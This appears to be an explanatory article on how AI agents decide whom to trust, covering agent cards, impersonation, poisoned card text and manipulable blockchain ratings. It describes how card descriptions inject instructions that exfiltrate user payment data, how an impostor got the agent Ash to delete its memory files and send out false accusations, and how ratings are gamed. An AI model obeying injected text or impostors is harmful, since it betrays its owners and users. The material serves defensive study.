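# Trust inheritance in multi-agent systems: how identity, reputation and metadata become attack surfaces

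## How one agent comes to trust another

An AI agent is a program that pursues a goal by choosing and taking actions on its own, usually with a large language model (LLM) making the choices. *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization* (Booth, Fisher and colleagues, 2026), a draft from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), similarly defines agents as systems that decide and act with limited human supervision to achieve complex goals. A multi-agent system combines several agents. Often one agent, the orchestrator, splits a task and assigns the parts to other agents, some of which may belong to strangers. Each agent acts on behalf of a principal, the person or organisation that is accountable for it.

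An orchestrator that hands out work has to decide how far to trust whoever receives it. This makes it the relying agent, a term adapted from "relying party" in computer security. In a set of tutorial slides, Jøsang (2009) points out that the relying party wants to assess how dependable the other party is, while the other party wants to present its own competence and honesty in a good light. He calls these activities "assessment" and "marketing".

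Most of what passes between agents is metadata, meaning information about an agent (its name, description, version, age, scores or team) as distinct from the work it does. Identity is the set of attributes that distinguishes one agent from others in a given setting, typically a name plus an address or a cryptographic key. Reputation is harder to define. Jøsang's 2007 lecture chapter, *Trust and Reputation Systems*, uses the dictionary definition, which is a thing's overall quality or character as people in general judge it. *Intelligent AI Delegation* (2026) instead defines reputation as the public, verifiable history of an agent's reliability, and trust as a private threshold that the delegating agent sets for the context. A star rating is only an opinion, but it can easily be mistaken for a verifiable history. Terms are often used loosely in this field, and NIST notes in the *Glossary*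 of its digital identity guidelines that many of them lack a single, consistent definition.

### An invoice agent

Here is an invented example. A company's orchestrator has a few hundred supplier invoices to process and no agent of its own that can do it, so it searches a public directory for an outside one. It finds this entry:

- Name: Quillbrook Invoices
- Description: "Reads supplier invoices, matches them to purchase orders and prepares payments"
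- Rating: 4.9 out of 5
- "Active for 14 months"
- "Member of the finance team"

The orchestrator has never dealt with Quillbrook, and no human will look at the choice before the work starts. All five items are metadata. (The last is also oddly vague for an outside agent, since the entry leaves open whose finance team it means and who put the label there.)

Authentication establishes who an agent is. It can show that whoever responds at Quillbrook's address holds the key registered under Quillbrook's name, and is therefore the same party as last month. Authorisation determines what the agent may do, such as open the invoice folder, draft a payment or release a payment. Trust concerns whether Quillbrook will do those things properly, which a valid key and a valid permission don't establish. A fully authenticated and authorised agent can still misread a bank account number, or change one on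 purpose.

Existing tools mostly deal with the first two questions. *Can Trustless Agents Be Trusted?* (2026), an empirical study of a blockchain registry for agents, observes that web certificates authenticate domains and decentralised identifiers establish identity, but neither covers conduct. It also notes that the two best-known agent protocols, the Model Context Protocol (MCP), which connects agents to tools, and Agent2Agent (A2A), which connects agents to each other, standardise communication but leave trust to be handled elsewhere. NIST's planned project on agent identity would cover identification, authorisation, delegation and logging inside enterprises. Booth and colleagues leave external agents from untrusted sources, which is Quillbrook's case, out of its initial scope. The project is at an early stage. NCCoE, the NIST centre that runs it, has published a summary of comments on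 the project's web page, *Software and SI Agent Identity and Authorization*, and is still soliciting more.

### Trust as an estimate and as a decision

Jøsang distinguishes two easily confused meanings of trust. Reliability trust is the subjective probability that another party will perform an action on which one's welfare depends. Decision trust is the willingness to depend on that party in a particular situation, even though it may go badly. In his example, a worn rope hangs from a third-floor window. A sensible person refuses to climb down it in a fire drill but uses it in a real fire, because the alternatives are worse, even though the person's estimate of the rope's reliability is the same.

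A little arithmetic shows why this matters for Quillbrook. Let *p* be the orchestrator's estimate that Quillbrook will handle an invoice properly, *G* the gain if it does and *L* the loss if it does not. On average, relying on Quillbrook pays when

*pG* > (1 − *p*)*L*, that is, when *p* > *L* / (*G* + *L*).

Suppose a correctly handled invoice saves €20. If Quillbrook can only read a trial invoice, and the worst outcome costs €100, the orchestrator needs *p* above about 83%. If Quillbrook can release payments and the worst outcome costs €50,000, it needs *p* above 99.96%. The agent and its 4.9 rating are the same in both cases, but the rating doesn't show whether *p* is above 99.96%, because an average of stars isn't a probability. Even this calculation may allow too much trust. Jøsang quotes Falcone and Castelfranchi, who argue that a possible loss can be intolerable however unlikely it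 is and however large the payoff.

### Trust inheritance

Trust inheritance means trusting an agent because of something it is linked to (an identity, a record, a group, a delegator) without checking what it is doing now. For example, if the orchestrator gives an agent called Quillbrook access to the payment system because it is labeled as part of the finance team, Quillbrook has inherited the trust placed in that team.

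The idea is older than LLM agents. Jøsang reports a 2001 study by the economist Steven Tadelis, which found that members of a group inherit an initial reputation, good or bad, from the group. Trust can also pass along a chain of recommendations, but Jøsang calls it only conditionally transitive, because the scopes have to match. In his example, Alice trusts Bob with childcare and Bob trusts Eric with car repairs. This doesn't mean Alice should leave her child with Eric. Even when the scopes match, trusting someone's recommendations ("referral trust") is different from trusting their work ("functional trust"). If Quillbrook earned its team label by producing good budget forecasts, the label is weak evidence about whether it should handle payments.

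There is still a decent reason to inherit trust, because a relying agent with no experience of its own has to depend on someone else's, and checking every action takes time and money. *Trust-Gated Capability Control* (2026) describes earlier work on what it calls a Trust-Vulnerability Paradox, in which higher trust between agents improves task success but also steadily increases over-exposure and drift in authorisation. A system that refused all inherited trust would therefore get less done, but it would keep more control than one that accepted it freely.

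### One decision, step by step

Researchers on reputation systems were dividing trust decisions into stages long before LLM agents existed. In *Taxonomy of trust*, Marti and Garcia-Molina (2006) distinguished three stages for peer-to-peer networks: gathering information, scoring and ranking, and response. In *A Survey of Attack and Defense Techniques for Reputation Systems*, Hoffman, Zage and Nita-Rotaru described a similar sequence in which a system takes in feedback, calculates a score and sends it to whoever makes the decision. For agents that receive evidence as text, it helps to treat reading as a separate step.

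The process starts when somebody produces the signal. Quillbrook's operator wrote the name and the description, past customers supplied the ratings, the directory counted the months, and some unknown party attached the team label. An attacker at this stage can write a false description or rate itself from accounts it controls, without breaking into anything. *Intelligent AI Delegation* mentions a subtler method, which is to accept only simple, low-risk jobs. Every rating is then honest, but the total still misleads anyone who has a hard job to assign.

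Next, the signal has to be stored and sent to the relying system. It may be stored in the directory's database, on a blockchain, or in a file on Quillbrook's own server, and an attacker who gains access to it can alter or replace it. Hoffman and colleagues describe the trade-off in where to keep scores. A central store can protect them well but does great damage if someone compromises it, while a distributed store makes each participant, including hostile ones, responsible for part of the data. An attacker can also block delivery. If the relying system has to keep working without the scores, it can't distinguish an agent with a terrible record from any other.

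The relying agent then reads the directory entry. If the agent is an LLM, it receives the entry as text alongside its own instructions, which allows a kind of attack that older reputation systems did not face. *Inter-Agent Trust Models* (Hu and Rong, 2025) lists prompt injection first among the LLM weaknesses that complicate trust. Because a model follows instructions in its input, a maliciously written input can redirect it. The entry's description field is part of that input, so an attacker can put instructions there. An attacker may also change how an agent is presented without changing the agent itself. In the threat model of *Trust the Brand, Lose Control* (Mao, Qian and colleagues, 2026), an attacker can alter the model name, tier or family that one subagent (an agent working under an orchestrator) displays, while the model endpoints and permissions stay fixed.

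Finally, the relying agent acts on its assessment by selecting the other agent, giving it access or paying it. Mao and colleagues divide this step into four grants of authority: who receives the work, who checks it, whose recommendation the orchestrator adopts, and who may make changes. They point out that selecting a subagent also determines its permissions. In one of their runs, a user asked for free disk space, and the orchestrator had a script that deleted every cache directory. It assigned the script's execution to an outside subagent falsely labeled as belonging to the orchestrator's own model family. Another subagent verified the action only after the deletion.

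At this last step the attacker can also change its own behaviour. Even if every signal was true and every message intact, Quillbrook can still redirect a payment once it has access, because the orchestrator based its decision on evidence about earlier jobs.

### Six bases of trust

Hu and Rong compared the trust assumptions behind several agent protocols and sorted the possible grounds for trust into six models. The protocols included A2A; the Agent Payments Protocol (AP2), which lets agents buy things for users; and ERC-8004, a proposed Ethereum standard with registries for agents' identity, reputation and validation.

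- *Brief* rests on signed claims, usually from a third party, such as an accounting body's certificate for Quillbrook. It is quick to check and portable, but depends on the issuer, and it can outlive the good behaviour it certifies.
- *Claim* is what an agent states about itself, for instance in an A2A agent card. It costs almost nothing and discovery would be difficult without it, but nobody has verified it.
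- *Proof* is cryptographic evidence that an agent took certain actions or that certain code ran. It can be expensive, and an agent can correctly prove that it carried out a harmful policy.
- *Stake* is collateral that the agent or its backer loses for misconduct. It requires someone to detect the misconduct, and it fails against an attacker who stands to gain more than the deposit.
- *Reputation* aggregates feedback on past interactions. It adapts over time and covers qualities that are hard to verify formally, but it lags behind events and invites manipulation.
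- *Constraint* limits what the agent is able to do, whatever its intentions. Hu and Rong call it a substitute for trust rather than a measure of it.

Quillbrook's entry seems to offer little basis for trust by this standard. The name and description are claims. The rating is reputation, and the age roughly is too. The team label might be a brief if the company's finance department had signed it, but otherwise it is another claim. The entry offers no proof or stake, and the company would have to impose any constraint itself.

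Hu and Rong conclude that no single model suffices. They recommend that systems start from minimal trust, use briefs for identity and discovery, and require proof and stake before high-impact actions. Reputation, they say, may influence ranking and how often to run extra checks, but should never be the only gate. They argue from protocol designs and earlier research, without an experiment to show how much a given combination would reduce attacks. Their rejection of any single model seems safe, since each has a failure that is obvious from its definition. The mixture they recommend is more of a design proposal. *Trust Without Trusting* (2026), which proposes its own protocol, lists the six categories among its academic foundations.

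### Common attacks

Six attacks recur in work on these signals, and several have more than one name. In *Attacks and vulnerabilities of trust and reputation models*, Such (2013) notes that whitewashing is also called the "change of identities problem" and the "re-enter vulnerability". Hoffman and colleagues call false praise for oneself "self-promoting", false blame "slandering", and agents that behave well at first so they can misbehave later "traitors".

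| Attack | What the attacker does | In the invoice example |
|---|---|---|
| Impersonation | Presents another agent's identity as its own | A stranger answers under Quillbrook's name |
| Sybil identities | Controls many identities and presents them as independent | Quillbrook's operator runs fifty "customers" |
| Whitewashing | Drops an identity with a bad record and returns under a new one | Quillbrook is a banned agent with a new name |
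| False praise | Submits or arranges undeserved positive reports | The fifty customers each give five stars |
| False blame | Submits false negative reports about others | They also give a rival one star |
| Building a record to betray it | Behaves well until a large enough opportunity arrives | Quillbrook handles small invoices well, then diverts a large payment |

These attacks combine easily. Sybil identities are mostly used to carry out the others, and *SoK* (2026), a survey of security in commerce between agents, adds another use, wash trading, in which one party trades with itself to create the appearance of business. The last attack in the table is the difficult one for anyone designing a score, because the good record is accurate until the betrayal.

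### Why metadata is fragile

Much metadata takes little effort to produce. A description can be a single sentence, and a new name is often free. Hu and Rong cite a 2001 result of Friedman and Resnick that even an ideal reputation system works only if honest feedback is plentiful and fake identities are hard to create. Some signals take more effort to produce than others. An account's age looks more reliable than its description because a fourteen-month history takes fourteen months to build honestly, but someone can still take over an old account.

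An agent's metadata can also change while its behaviour stays the same. In TRUSTFORK, a benchmark by Mao and colleagues, one of four subagents has a risky goal, and a task can change a subagent's displayed identity without changing its underlying model. Swapping the model-family labels made the orchestrator obtain the risky subagent's response nearly three times as often. Better data handling only partly helps. *Blockchain Empowered Trustworthy Agent Networks* (2026) examines whether protocol metadata and other information have a verifiable source, are protected from alteration and are recent enough. These properties are useful, but a description from Quillbrook can have all three and still be false.

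Trust information can also be out of date. A score covers conduct up to the last report, and a credential describes the agent on the day of issue. Software can change far more abruptly than the businesses that ratings were designed for. Hu and Rong recommend resetting trust after new model weights, a change of ownership or a security incident, and treating major updates as a probationary period. Without such a rule, Quillbrook's operator could replace the underlying model overnight, and the directory would still show 4.9 and fourteen months.

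## Names, agent cards and other self-descriptions

Under A2A, an operator publishes claims such as Quillbrook's name and description in an agent card, a machine-readable file that describes the agent. Most research on agents' self-descriptions concerns these cards, but display names in chat programs raise much the same problem.

### Inside an agent card

An agent card is a JSON file that the operator usually places at a fixed path on its web server. Guirao Aguilera, Misra and López-Morales (2026), in *We Have All the Cards*, count 14 card fields in version 1.0 of A2A. The eight mandatory fields are name, description, version, skills (the work the agent offers to do), capabilities (technical features such as streaming), supported interfaces, and the default input and output formats. The optional fields cover the provider, a documentation link, an icon, authentication methods, security requirements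 and signatures.

Four of these fields hold free text: name, description, provider and skills. The skills field is usually the longest, because each skill has its own name, description, tags and sample requests. Quillbrook might list a skill named "Match invoice", with a two-sentence description and a few sample customer requests. The A2A specification contains rules for a card's structure but no guidance on whether to believe its contents.

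Before the orchestrator can send Quillbrook a task, it has to find Quillbrook's agent card. A2A doesn't prescribe how, so the orchestrator may get the address from a registry, a user or a configuration file, or it may try the fixed path. It then downloads the card. It may also verify a signature or authenticate itself to get a fuller version, as *Agent-Canary-Mas* (2026) explains, but it can skip both steps. Next it copies the card's free text and the user's request into its language model's context window (the text the model works from), and the model chooses an agent. If the model chooses Quillbrook, the orchestrator sends it the task through an interface both support.

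An attack through the card's text can therefore succeed before Quillbrook has received anything, so monitoring Quillbrook's conduct can't prevent it. The attack doesn't require a working agent. Guirao Aguilera and colleagues point out that an attacker can register a cheap domain and publish a card there without breaking into any system. They consider it worse if the attacker takes over a legitimate provider's domain and replaces its card, because the new card inherits whatever approval the provider had earned.

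An agent card can mislead in three ways, which call for different remedies. A stranger can publish a card under Quillbrook's name. Quillbrook can publish a card under its own name and lie about what it does. Either of them can also include text that the model treats as an instruction. Proof of identity would expose the impersonation, but not the false claims or the embedded instructions.

### False names

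The best-documented case of a false name comes from a Discord chat server, where a human posed as an agent's owner. In *Agents of Chaos*, Shapira, Wendler and colleagues (2026) gave twenty researchers two weeks to probe and attack a small group of agents. The agents ran on OpenClaw, an open-source framework that connects a language model to memory, tools and messaging. They had email accounts, could run commands on their own virtual machines and talked to people on Discord. The owner of one agent, Ash, went by the name Chris.

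A researcher who did not own the agent Ash asked it for sensitive information about other users, and Ash refused. The researcher then changed their display name to "Chris", the owner's name, and tried again in the same channel. Ash refused again because it noticed that the name did not match the Discord user ID, which stays the same when a display name changes. The researcher then opened a new private channel, still as "Chris". Ash had no access there to the earlier conversation, and it accepted the name as proof of ownership. It followed the impostor's instructions to delete the files that held its memory, tool settings and character, and it let the impostor change its name and reassign administrative access.

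In the first channel, Ash could compare the new "Chris" with an account it had just turned away, but in the second it had only a name and a tone of voice to judge by. Shapira and colleagues suggest writing the owner's permanent user ID into the agent's standing instructions. That would help on Discord, but identifying the owner gets harder when an agent works across several services, some of which may not offer a stable identifier.

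This is a single success, so it doesn't give a success rate. Several researchers had tried and failed to impersonate the owner before someone found the private-channel route. The trick did work again after the two weeks were over, when Natalie Shapira used it to tell Ash about an invented emergency and Ash emailed accusations against a named person to its whole mailing list. In a separate test, an agent dismissed fake administrator tags that a researcher had typed into a message, on the grounds that such tags confer no authority. Display names don't confer authority either, but the chat software shows them outside the message, which may make them look more official.

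Similar confusion can arise between agents. Unit 42, the threat research team of the security company Palo Alto Networks, warns of rogue A2A cards whose names or skills closely resemble those of legitimate agents. In *A2ASecBench*, Li, Chu and colleagues (2026) measured how often models choose such cards. They generated realistic cards, made ten near-copies of each and asked a model to choose one card for a task. On average, the model chose a card other than the original in about 82% of trials, with little difference between travel, healthcare and finance.

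That sounds alarming until one compares it with guessing. With ten fakes and one original, a model that chose at random would pick a fake 91% of the time. Li and colleagues also ran a follow-up with different numbers of fakes, and the same comparison helps there:

| Fakes beside the original | Attack success, as Li and colleagues report it | Random choice |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 76% | 75% |
| 5 | 87% | 83% |
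| 7 | 95% | 88% |
| 10 | 82% (main test), 99% (follow-up) | 91% |

The last column is *k* / (*k* + 1) for *k* fakes. On these numbers the models had little ability to spot the original, but that does not mean a single fake card beats a real one four times out of five. The main test averaged several models, which may explain why its figure for ten fakes is so much lower than the follow-up's.

It is also unclear how a model could have done well. The basic instructions were only to choose a card capable of the task, and the copies listed almost the same skills. One kind of copy replaced a letter in the name with an identical-looking Cyrillic letter, which ordinary software can detect. Another raised the version number from 1.0.0 to 1.0.1, and nothing in the two cards shows which came first. To settle that, the orchestrator needs a record from outside the text, such as a signature, which can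 show who published a card and whether anyone has altered it since.

Some systems avoid the problem because they don't search for agents. LangGraph, a framework in which developers connect agents in advance, has no discovery step, so Li and colleagues could not run their card attacks on it. The company in the invoice example can't avoid searching, because it had no suitable agent and went to the directory to find one.

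### False claims under a true name

Even if the orchestrator has the real Quillbrook's card, the description on it is still an advertisement, and its wording affects which agent gets the work. *An Exploration of Attacks on AI Agent Systems* (2026) reports trials in which two models, one of them GPT-4, acted as orchestrators and chose between agents for jobs such as booking a flight. They picked the agent with the shorter name 96.7% of the time. They picked the agent with the longer description 89.6% of the time and did the job themselves in the remaining cases, never picking the agent with the shorter description. They chose the agent with the more positive description about 98% of the time, and still 84% of the time when the two descriptions were similarly positive. Whether an agent's address looked local or random made almost no difference.

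None of those cards needed to contain a false claim. GPT-4 is an old model, and newer models may be less influenced by a card's wording, but Quillbrook's operator could write a longer and more cheerful description in a few minutes. Being chosen often is therefore poor evidence that an agent is good at its job.

Li and colleagues studied capability cloaking, their term for a mismatch between an agent's card and how the agent behaves once selected. They placed one agent with an ordinary-looking card in an otherwise honest system and had it fabricate its answers. The system's score on harmless tasks fell from 0.853 to 0.682 in travel, from 0.872 to 0.595 in healthcare and from 0.962 to 0.749 in finance. They counted the attack as successful if the system did not detect the mismatch, and it succeeded every time.

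The agent had instructions to inflate every number at least a hundredfold and to attach a banner declaring all its data fabricated. Li and colleagues adapted the system from A2A's official sample code. It consisted of a front end, a host agent and three remote agents, with no separate component to compare an agent's behavior with the claims on its card. The 100% figure mostly reflects the lack of such a check.

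### Text that steers the model

Instructions in a card are a form of prompt injection. *Agent in the Middle*, a blog post about A2A cards by the security company LevelBlue, compares this to a buffer overflow, an old type of software flaw in which input data runs as code. *One Agent to Rule Them All*, a conference talk, attributes the weakness to putting an outside agent's card into the delegating agent's instructions.

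Keysight's *Agent Card Poisoning* (2026) demonstrates the attack with a hotel booking. The host agent, the orchestrator, downloads and stores the cards of all its remote agents before any user makes a request. One card's description contains malicious instructions. A user then submits a booking with a name, travel dates and payment card details. The host builds a prompt from the request, all the stored cards and a list of tools, and uses its model to generate a plan. The plan's first step is to send the entire booking to an outside address from the poisoned description, before passing the task to the hotel agent. The host carries out the plan because each step uses an approved tool in a valid way.

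The data has left before the remote agent does any work. In this scenario, the malicious agent was about to receive the booking anyway. It would probably be more worrying if a card could redirect a user's data even when the model chose a different agent. The demonstration doesn't include this case, but it might be possible because the host puts every stored card into the prompt.

The attack also depended on the host's permissions, which let its model send data to any web address. A host that could reach only its agents' declared addresses would have blocked the transfer, regardless of the card's contents. Keysight, which sells a testing product that simulates this attack, showed that it can work but reported no success rate.

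Few studies have measured attack rates for A2A. Deshmukh, Rajurkar and Mamidwar (2026) studied card poisoning in a controlled testbed and, according to Guirao Aguilera and colleagues, showed that altered cards can redirect an orchestrator to an attacker's address. *Security Analysis of Agentic AI Communication Protocols* (Louck, Stulman and Dvir, 2025) compares A2A with two other protocols, but it tests only the other two and assesses A2A from existing literature.

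### Ten ways to manipulate a card

Guirao Aguilera and colleagues sort ten agent card manipulations into three groups by the attacker's aim. The examples in the last column are invented.

| Aim | Manipulation | How it might look in Quillbrook's card |
|---|---|---|
| Manipulate selection | Indirect injection | An explicit order to the model to disregard its earlier instructions |
| | Ranking manipulation | An accuracy figure with nothing behind it, or "industry-leading" |
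| | Evaluator manipulation | A request that any security checker return a harmless verdict |
| Misrepresent capabilities | Skill deception | A "Match invoice" skill that does something else |
| | Skill chaining | One skill that reads bank details and another that sends messages, harmless until someone combines them |
| | Out-of-context skills | A cryptocurrency transfer skill on an invoice reader |
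| Evade detection | Unicode tricks | Lookalike characters that disguise an instruction |
| | Context pollution | Pages of harmless text around one harmful sentence |
| | URL pivot | A service address that leads somewhere other than Quillbrook |
| | Metadata gaps | Missing or contradictory fields that confuse a checker |

The groups overlap. A request to a security checker is surely also a way to evade detection, and an attacker can combine several manipulations in one card. Ranking manipulation is also hard to distinguish from ordinary advertising, since most honest companies describe themselves in flattering terms. Guirao Aguilera and colleagues expect eight of the ten to transfer directly to MCP, which also passes free-text descriptions to a model.

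### Cards on the public web

To find out what real agent cards contain, Guirao Aguilera and colleagues requested one from each of 36.1 million domains in a March 2026 web index. They found 310 valid cards, about one per 116,000 domains. Two people independently labelled each card from its text alone and agreed on 300. Because most cards were plainly harmless, they would have agreed on about 84% by chance. Cohen's kappa, which corrects for chance agreement, was 0.804, where 1 is perfect agreement. After they discussed the other ten cards, the final count was 282 benign, 27 suspicious and 1 malicious.

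Guirao Aguilera and colleagues single out the card for Einstein, a cryptocurrency agent from emc2ai. Its description advertised 94.7% accuracy and the widest protocol support in the industry. A sentence in the middle, about how to recommend crypto agents and blockchain tools, ended with "Einstein should be the top recommendation". The sentence gives no direct order, and a human would probably take it for pushy marketing, but a model choosing an agent might take it as guidance. It is unknown whether any orchestrator did.

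This sample is too small to show how common card attacks are or will become. The survey also covered only cards at the standard public location, so it would have missed any in private registries. Attackers may also have little reason to write poisoned cards yet, if few orchestrators look for agents on the open web.

### Screening cards before use

Guirao Aguilera and colleagues propose SecCard, a filter that examines an agent card before the orchestrator's model reads it. Layer 1 checks that the card has the eight mandatory fields. Layer 2A uses fixed rules to look for warning signs such as instruction-like phrases, superlatives, invisible characters, suspicious addresses, very long descriptions, and skills whose vocabulary doesn't match the agent's description. Each sign adds points, and a card counts as benign below 3 points, suspicious from 3 to 7, and malicious at 8 or more.

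Layer 2B gives the card's text to a separate language model, the judge, which returns one of the same three verdicts. The judge has no tools or memory, so a card that takes control of it can only make it return a wrong verdict. On the Einstein card, the fixed rules produced "suspicious" and the judges "malicious". SecCard has no set formula for combining the layers. Whoever deploys it decides what to do with a suspicious card.

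Most of the evidence concerns Layer 2B, for which Guirao Aguilera and colleagues tried nine models. In one test, they applied each of the ten manipulations to 60 benign cards from their survey, producing 600 altered cards. The best judge, GPT-5.5, caught 97.0% of the altered cards and wrongly flagged 1.7% of the originals. The second figure is not very precise because it represents a single card out of 60.

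Another test used 260 manipulated cards that a language model had written from scratch. All nine judges had the same instructions and cards, yet recall ranged from 25.8% for Mistral Nemo, a small open-weight model, to 92.3% for GPT-5.5. The set contained no benign cards, so the test couldn't measure false alarms. Every judge caught explicit instructions (indirect injections) more often than boasts (ranking manipulations). Claude Opus 4.8, for example, caught 97% of the indirect injections but only 57% of the ranking manipulations.

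GPT-5.5 did less well on the 310 deployed cards. Of these, 28 were untrusted (either suspicious or malicious), and GPT-5.5 caught 25 of them (89.3%). It also flagged 14 of the 282 benign cards (5.0%), so only 25 of its 39 alarms (64%) were right. The other 14 would have turned away a harmless agent or wasted a reviewer's time.

That 64% depends heavily on the share of cards that are untrusted, which was 9% in the survey. If the share were 1%, then out of 10,000 cards GPT-5.5 would catch about 89 of the 100 untrusted ones and flag about 490 of the 9,900 benign ones, so only 15% of the cards it flagged would be untrusted.

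Switching judges mostly trades one kind of error for another. Microsoft's Phi-4 caught all 28 untrusted cards but flagged 46.5% of the benign ones, so it would be nearly useless as an automatic gate. Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite flagged only two benign cards and missed five untrusted ones, but it caught just 68.8% of the altered cards in the earlier test.

All of these scores measure agreement with labels that describe text. If a dishonest operator wrote a modest, consistent card, the card would be labeled "benign" and a perfect judge would let it through. The cloaked agents in Li and colleagues' benchmark had such cards. Guirao Aguilera and colleagues also did not test whether their manipulated cards would have fooled an orchestrator, so a card that gets past the judge isn't necessarily a successful attack.

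The judge is itself a language model reading hostile text, which is the situation SecCard exists to prevent. On the altered real cards, GPT-5.5 caught 97% of the attempts to manipulate the evaluator, and Mistral Nemo caught 20%. Isolating the judge limits the damage, but an attacker needs only a wrong verdict. An attacker who knows which model is the judge could also test drafts on it until one passes, and Guirao Aguilera and colleagues leave attackers who adapt over time to future work. The judge also reads only the first 6 kilobytes of a card's text, which covers more than 95% of the deployed cards in full. An instruction placed after that point could reach the orchestrator without the judge reading it, although the fixed rules might flag the card for its length.

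## Ratings and performance metrics

Quillbrook's directory entry shows a rating of 4.9 out of 5. It could instead show a download count, a benchmark score or an accuracy figure, and an orchestrator that ranks agents by number would probably use any of them. But different people produce these numbers, and outsiders can check some far more easily than others.

| Number | Example | Who produces it | Who can check it |
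|---|---|---|---|
| Self-reported metric | "99% of invoices matched" | The agent's operator | Someone with access to the operator's records, so usually nobody outside |
| Usage count | "4,000 downloads" | The platform that hosts the agent | The platform, if it logs who made each download |
| Benchmark result | "Solves 70% of test tasks" | A tester, or the operator | Anyone with the test and access to the same version of the agent |
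| Client rating | "4.9 out of 5" | Clients, or people posing as clients | Someone who can see the job and the payment for it |

The rows can overlap. If Quillbrook's operator runs a public benchmark ten times and publishes only the best result, that figure is self-reported, even if it carries the benchmark's name. The accuracy figure on Einstein's card is also self-reported, even if a directory copies it into a column headed "Performance".

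### How a client rates an agent on ERC-8004

The ERC-8004 standard puts client ratings on blockchains, which are shared ledgers that anyone can read and nobody can easily rewrite. This makes the ratings easier to study than those a company keeps in a private database. Anyone with a cryptographic key can have an address on a blockchain and write to the ledger for a small fee. ERC-8004 went live on Ethereum on 29 January 2026, and a few days later on BNB Smart Chain (BSC) and Base, where fees are lower. For *Can Trustless Agents Be Trusted?*, Xiong, Li and colleagues collected every identity and reputation entry on the three chains up to 13 May 2026, a total of 173,473 agents and about 155,000 ratings.

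ERC-8004 has three registries. The identity registry gives each agent a number and a token, and the token points to a registration file with the agent's name, description and services (the address of its A2A agent card, for example). Whoever holds the token controls the entry and can sell it.

The reputation registry holds the ratings. To submit one, a client sends the agent's number, a value, and up to two tags that identify what the value measures. The client can also link to a file with details of the task or payment. The registry rejects the rating if it comes from the agent's registered owner or operator, and makes no other check on who is rating. A client can later revoke a rating, which marks it as revoked but doesn't erase it, and anyone can attach a reply. The registry stores no overall score. To get one, a relying agent must supply a list of raters, and optionally a tag, and the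 registry returns the mean of their ratings.

The validation registry is for independent checks of an agent's work. A validator might rerun the job with its own money at stake, or supply a cryptographic proof. This could be the most useful registry for separating good work from bad, but Xiong and colleagues found no working deployment on any of the three chains.

The rule on who may rate an agent has loosened. In the original draft of *ERC-8004* (De Rossi, Crapis and Ellis, 2025), an agent accepting a task authorised its client to leave feedback. A later draft from Ethereum kept this as a signed permission and limited scores to between 0 and 100. The deployed version has neither restriction. The permission would have stopped strangers from posting false complaints but done little about false praise, because Quillbrook's operator could authorise its own fifty "customers". According to the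 later draft, pre-authorisation only partly mitigates spam.

ERC-8004 ratings are a history of what various addresses wrote about an agent. Quicknode's *ERC-8004 Reputation Registry*, a guide for developers, overstates them by describing them as a history of how the agent has actually performed.

In the identity registry, Xiong and colleagues found a valid registration file with at least one service for only 3% of agents on Ethereum, 4% on BSC and 15% on Base. They established only that the file declared a service, although their abstract calls these services live. The share of agents that would respond to a request could therefore be lower. It could also be somewhat higher, because a quarter of Base's agents had files in the wrong format, and some of those agents may work. More than half of BSC registrations have essentially the same description, of an AI-driven trading agent.

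### Ratings on different scales

Xiong and colleagues set four conditions a score must meet before an agent can rely on it in the presence of an attacker. The ratings behind it must be comparable, a few bad ratings must not be able to shift the score arbitrarily, each rating must reflect a real interaction, and manipulating the score must cost an attacker more than they can gain. They conclude that ERC-8004's ratings currently meet none of these conditions.

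Even honest ratings can't be compared directly if clients use different scales. Suppose two delighted clients rate Quillbrook. One submits 5, meaning five stars, and the other submits 100, meaning 100%. The average is 52.5. Something like this seems to have happened on Ethereum, where 19 ratings carry the tag "review". Their median is 4, but a quarter of them are 86 or higher. The standard offers filtering by tag as a remedy, but that doesn't help here because both scales appear under the same tag. SATI's *Agent Reputation Guide* recommends that catalogues store one star as 20, two as 40 and so on. This works if everyone does it, but the registry doesn't enforce it.

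The designers left the value field open so that it could hold uptime, response time or revenue as well as opinions. On Base, 764 records have values above 100, and 730 of those are revenue figures. Revenue records average about 1,640. If Quillbrook had twenty ratings of 80 and somebody added one revenue record of that size, its unfiltered average would rise to about 154.

A client usually can't know an agent's total revenue unless all payments go to one public wallet, because it otherwise sees only its own payments. A revenue figure in the reputation registry may therefore come from the agent itself, even if another address submitted it.

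An agent's rating on one chain is also a poor guide to its rating on another. Xiong and colleagues compared 159 agents rated on both BSC and Base and found almost no correlation between their average scores on the two chains (0.05, where 1 would be a perfect correlation). The averages may measure different things, since common tags on BSC include "personality" and "knowledge", while those on Base include "contractrisk" and "counterparty". Nearly all of these agents also scored between 90 and 100 on BSC, which leaves little variation to correlate with the Base scores. The low correlation could therefore arise without any manipulation of the ratings.

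### Moving an average

The registry's summary is an arithmetic mean, and the deployed contract accepts any value between −10³⁸ and 10³⁸. One rating can therefore move the mean anywhere. Let an agent have *n* ratings with mean *m*, and let an attacker want the mean to be *t*. After one more rating *v*, the mean is (*nm* + *v*) / (*n* + 1). Setting this equal to *t* gives

*v* = (*n* + 1)*t* − *nm*.

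The most-rated agent in the data has 1,552 ratings that average 99.9. Xiong and colleagues calculate that an attacker could bring that average down to zero with a single rating of about −155,000. Honest ratings offer no practical protection, since an agent would need around 10³⁷ of them before the attacker's rating became too large for the contract.

This is a calculation, and the paper doesn't report that anyone carried out the attack. A rating of −155,000 would also be easy to spot, and an agent relying on the ratings could discard everything outside 0 to 100 with one line of code.

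With limits on the values, the attacker needs more ratings, though often not many more. If *V* is the highest value allowed, then *k* extra ratings of *V* bring the mean to (*nm* + *kV*) / (*n* + *k*). For this to reach *t*, the attacker needs

*k* = ⌈*n*(*t* − *m*) / (*V* − *t*)⌉,

where the brackets mean rounding up to a whole number. Suppose Quillbrook has 20 ratings that average 80, and the orchestrator accepts only agents with at least 90. Its operator needs 20 × 10 / 10 = 20 ratings of 100. The median fee on Base is $0.0027 per rating, so the total comes to about $0.054, which happens to be roughly what one rating costs on Ethereum. The operator doesn't even need twenty addresses. The registry lets one address rate the same agent repeatedly, and on Base one did so 1,181 times.

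Most agents are easier targets than this because they have so few ratings. The average rated agent has 2.0 ratings on Ethereum, 6.8 on BSC and 4.3 on Base. Xiong and colleagues applied the bounded formula to tags that appear to use a 0–100 scale, and found that the median agent on each chain needs one extra rating of 100 to reach 90. Between 68% and 88% of agents, depending on the chain, need five or fewer.

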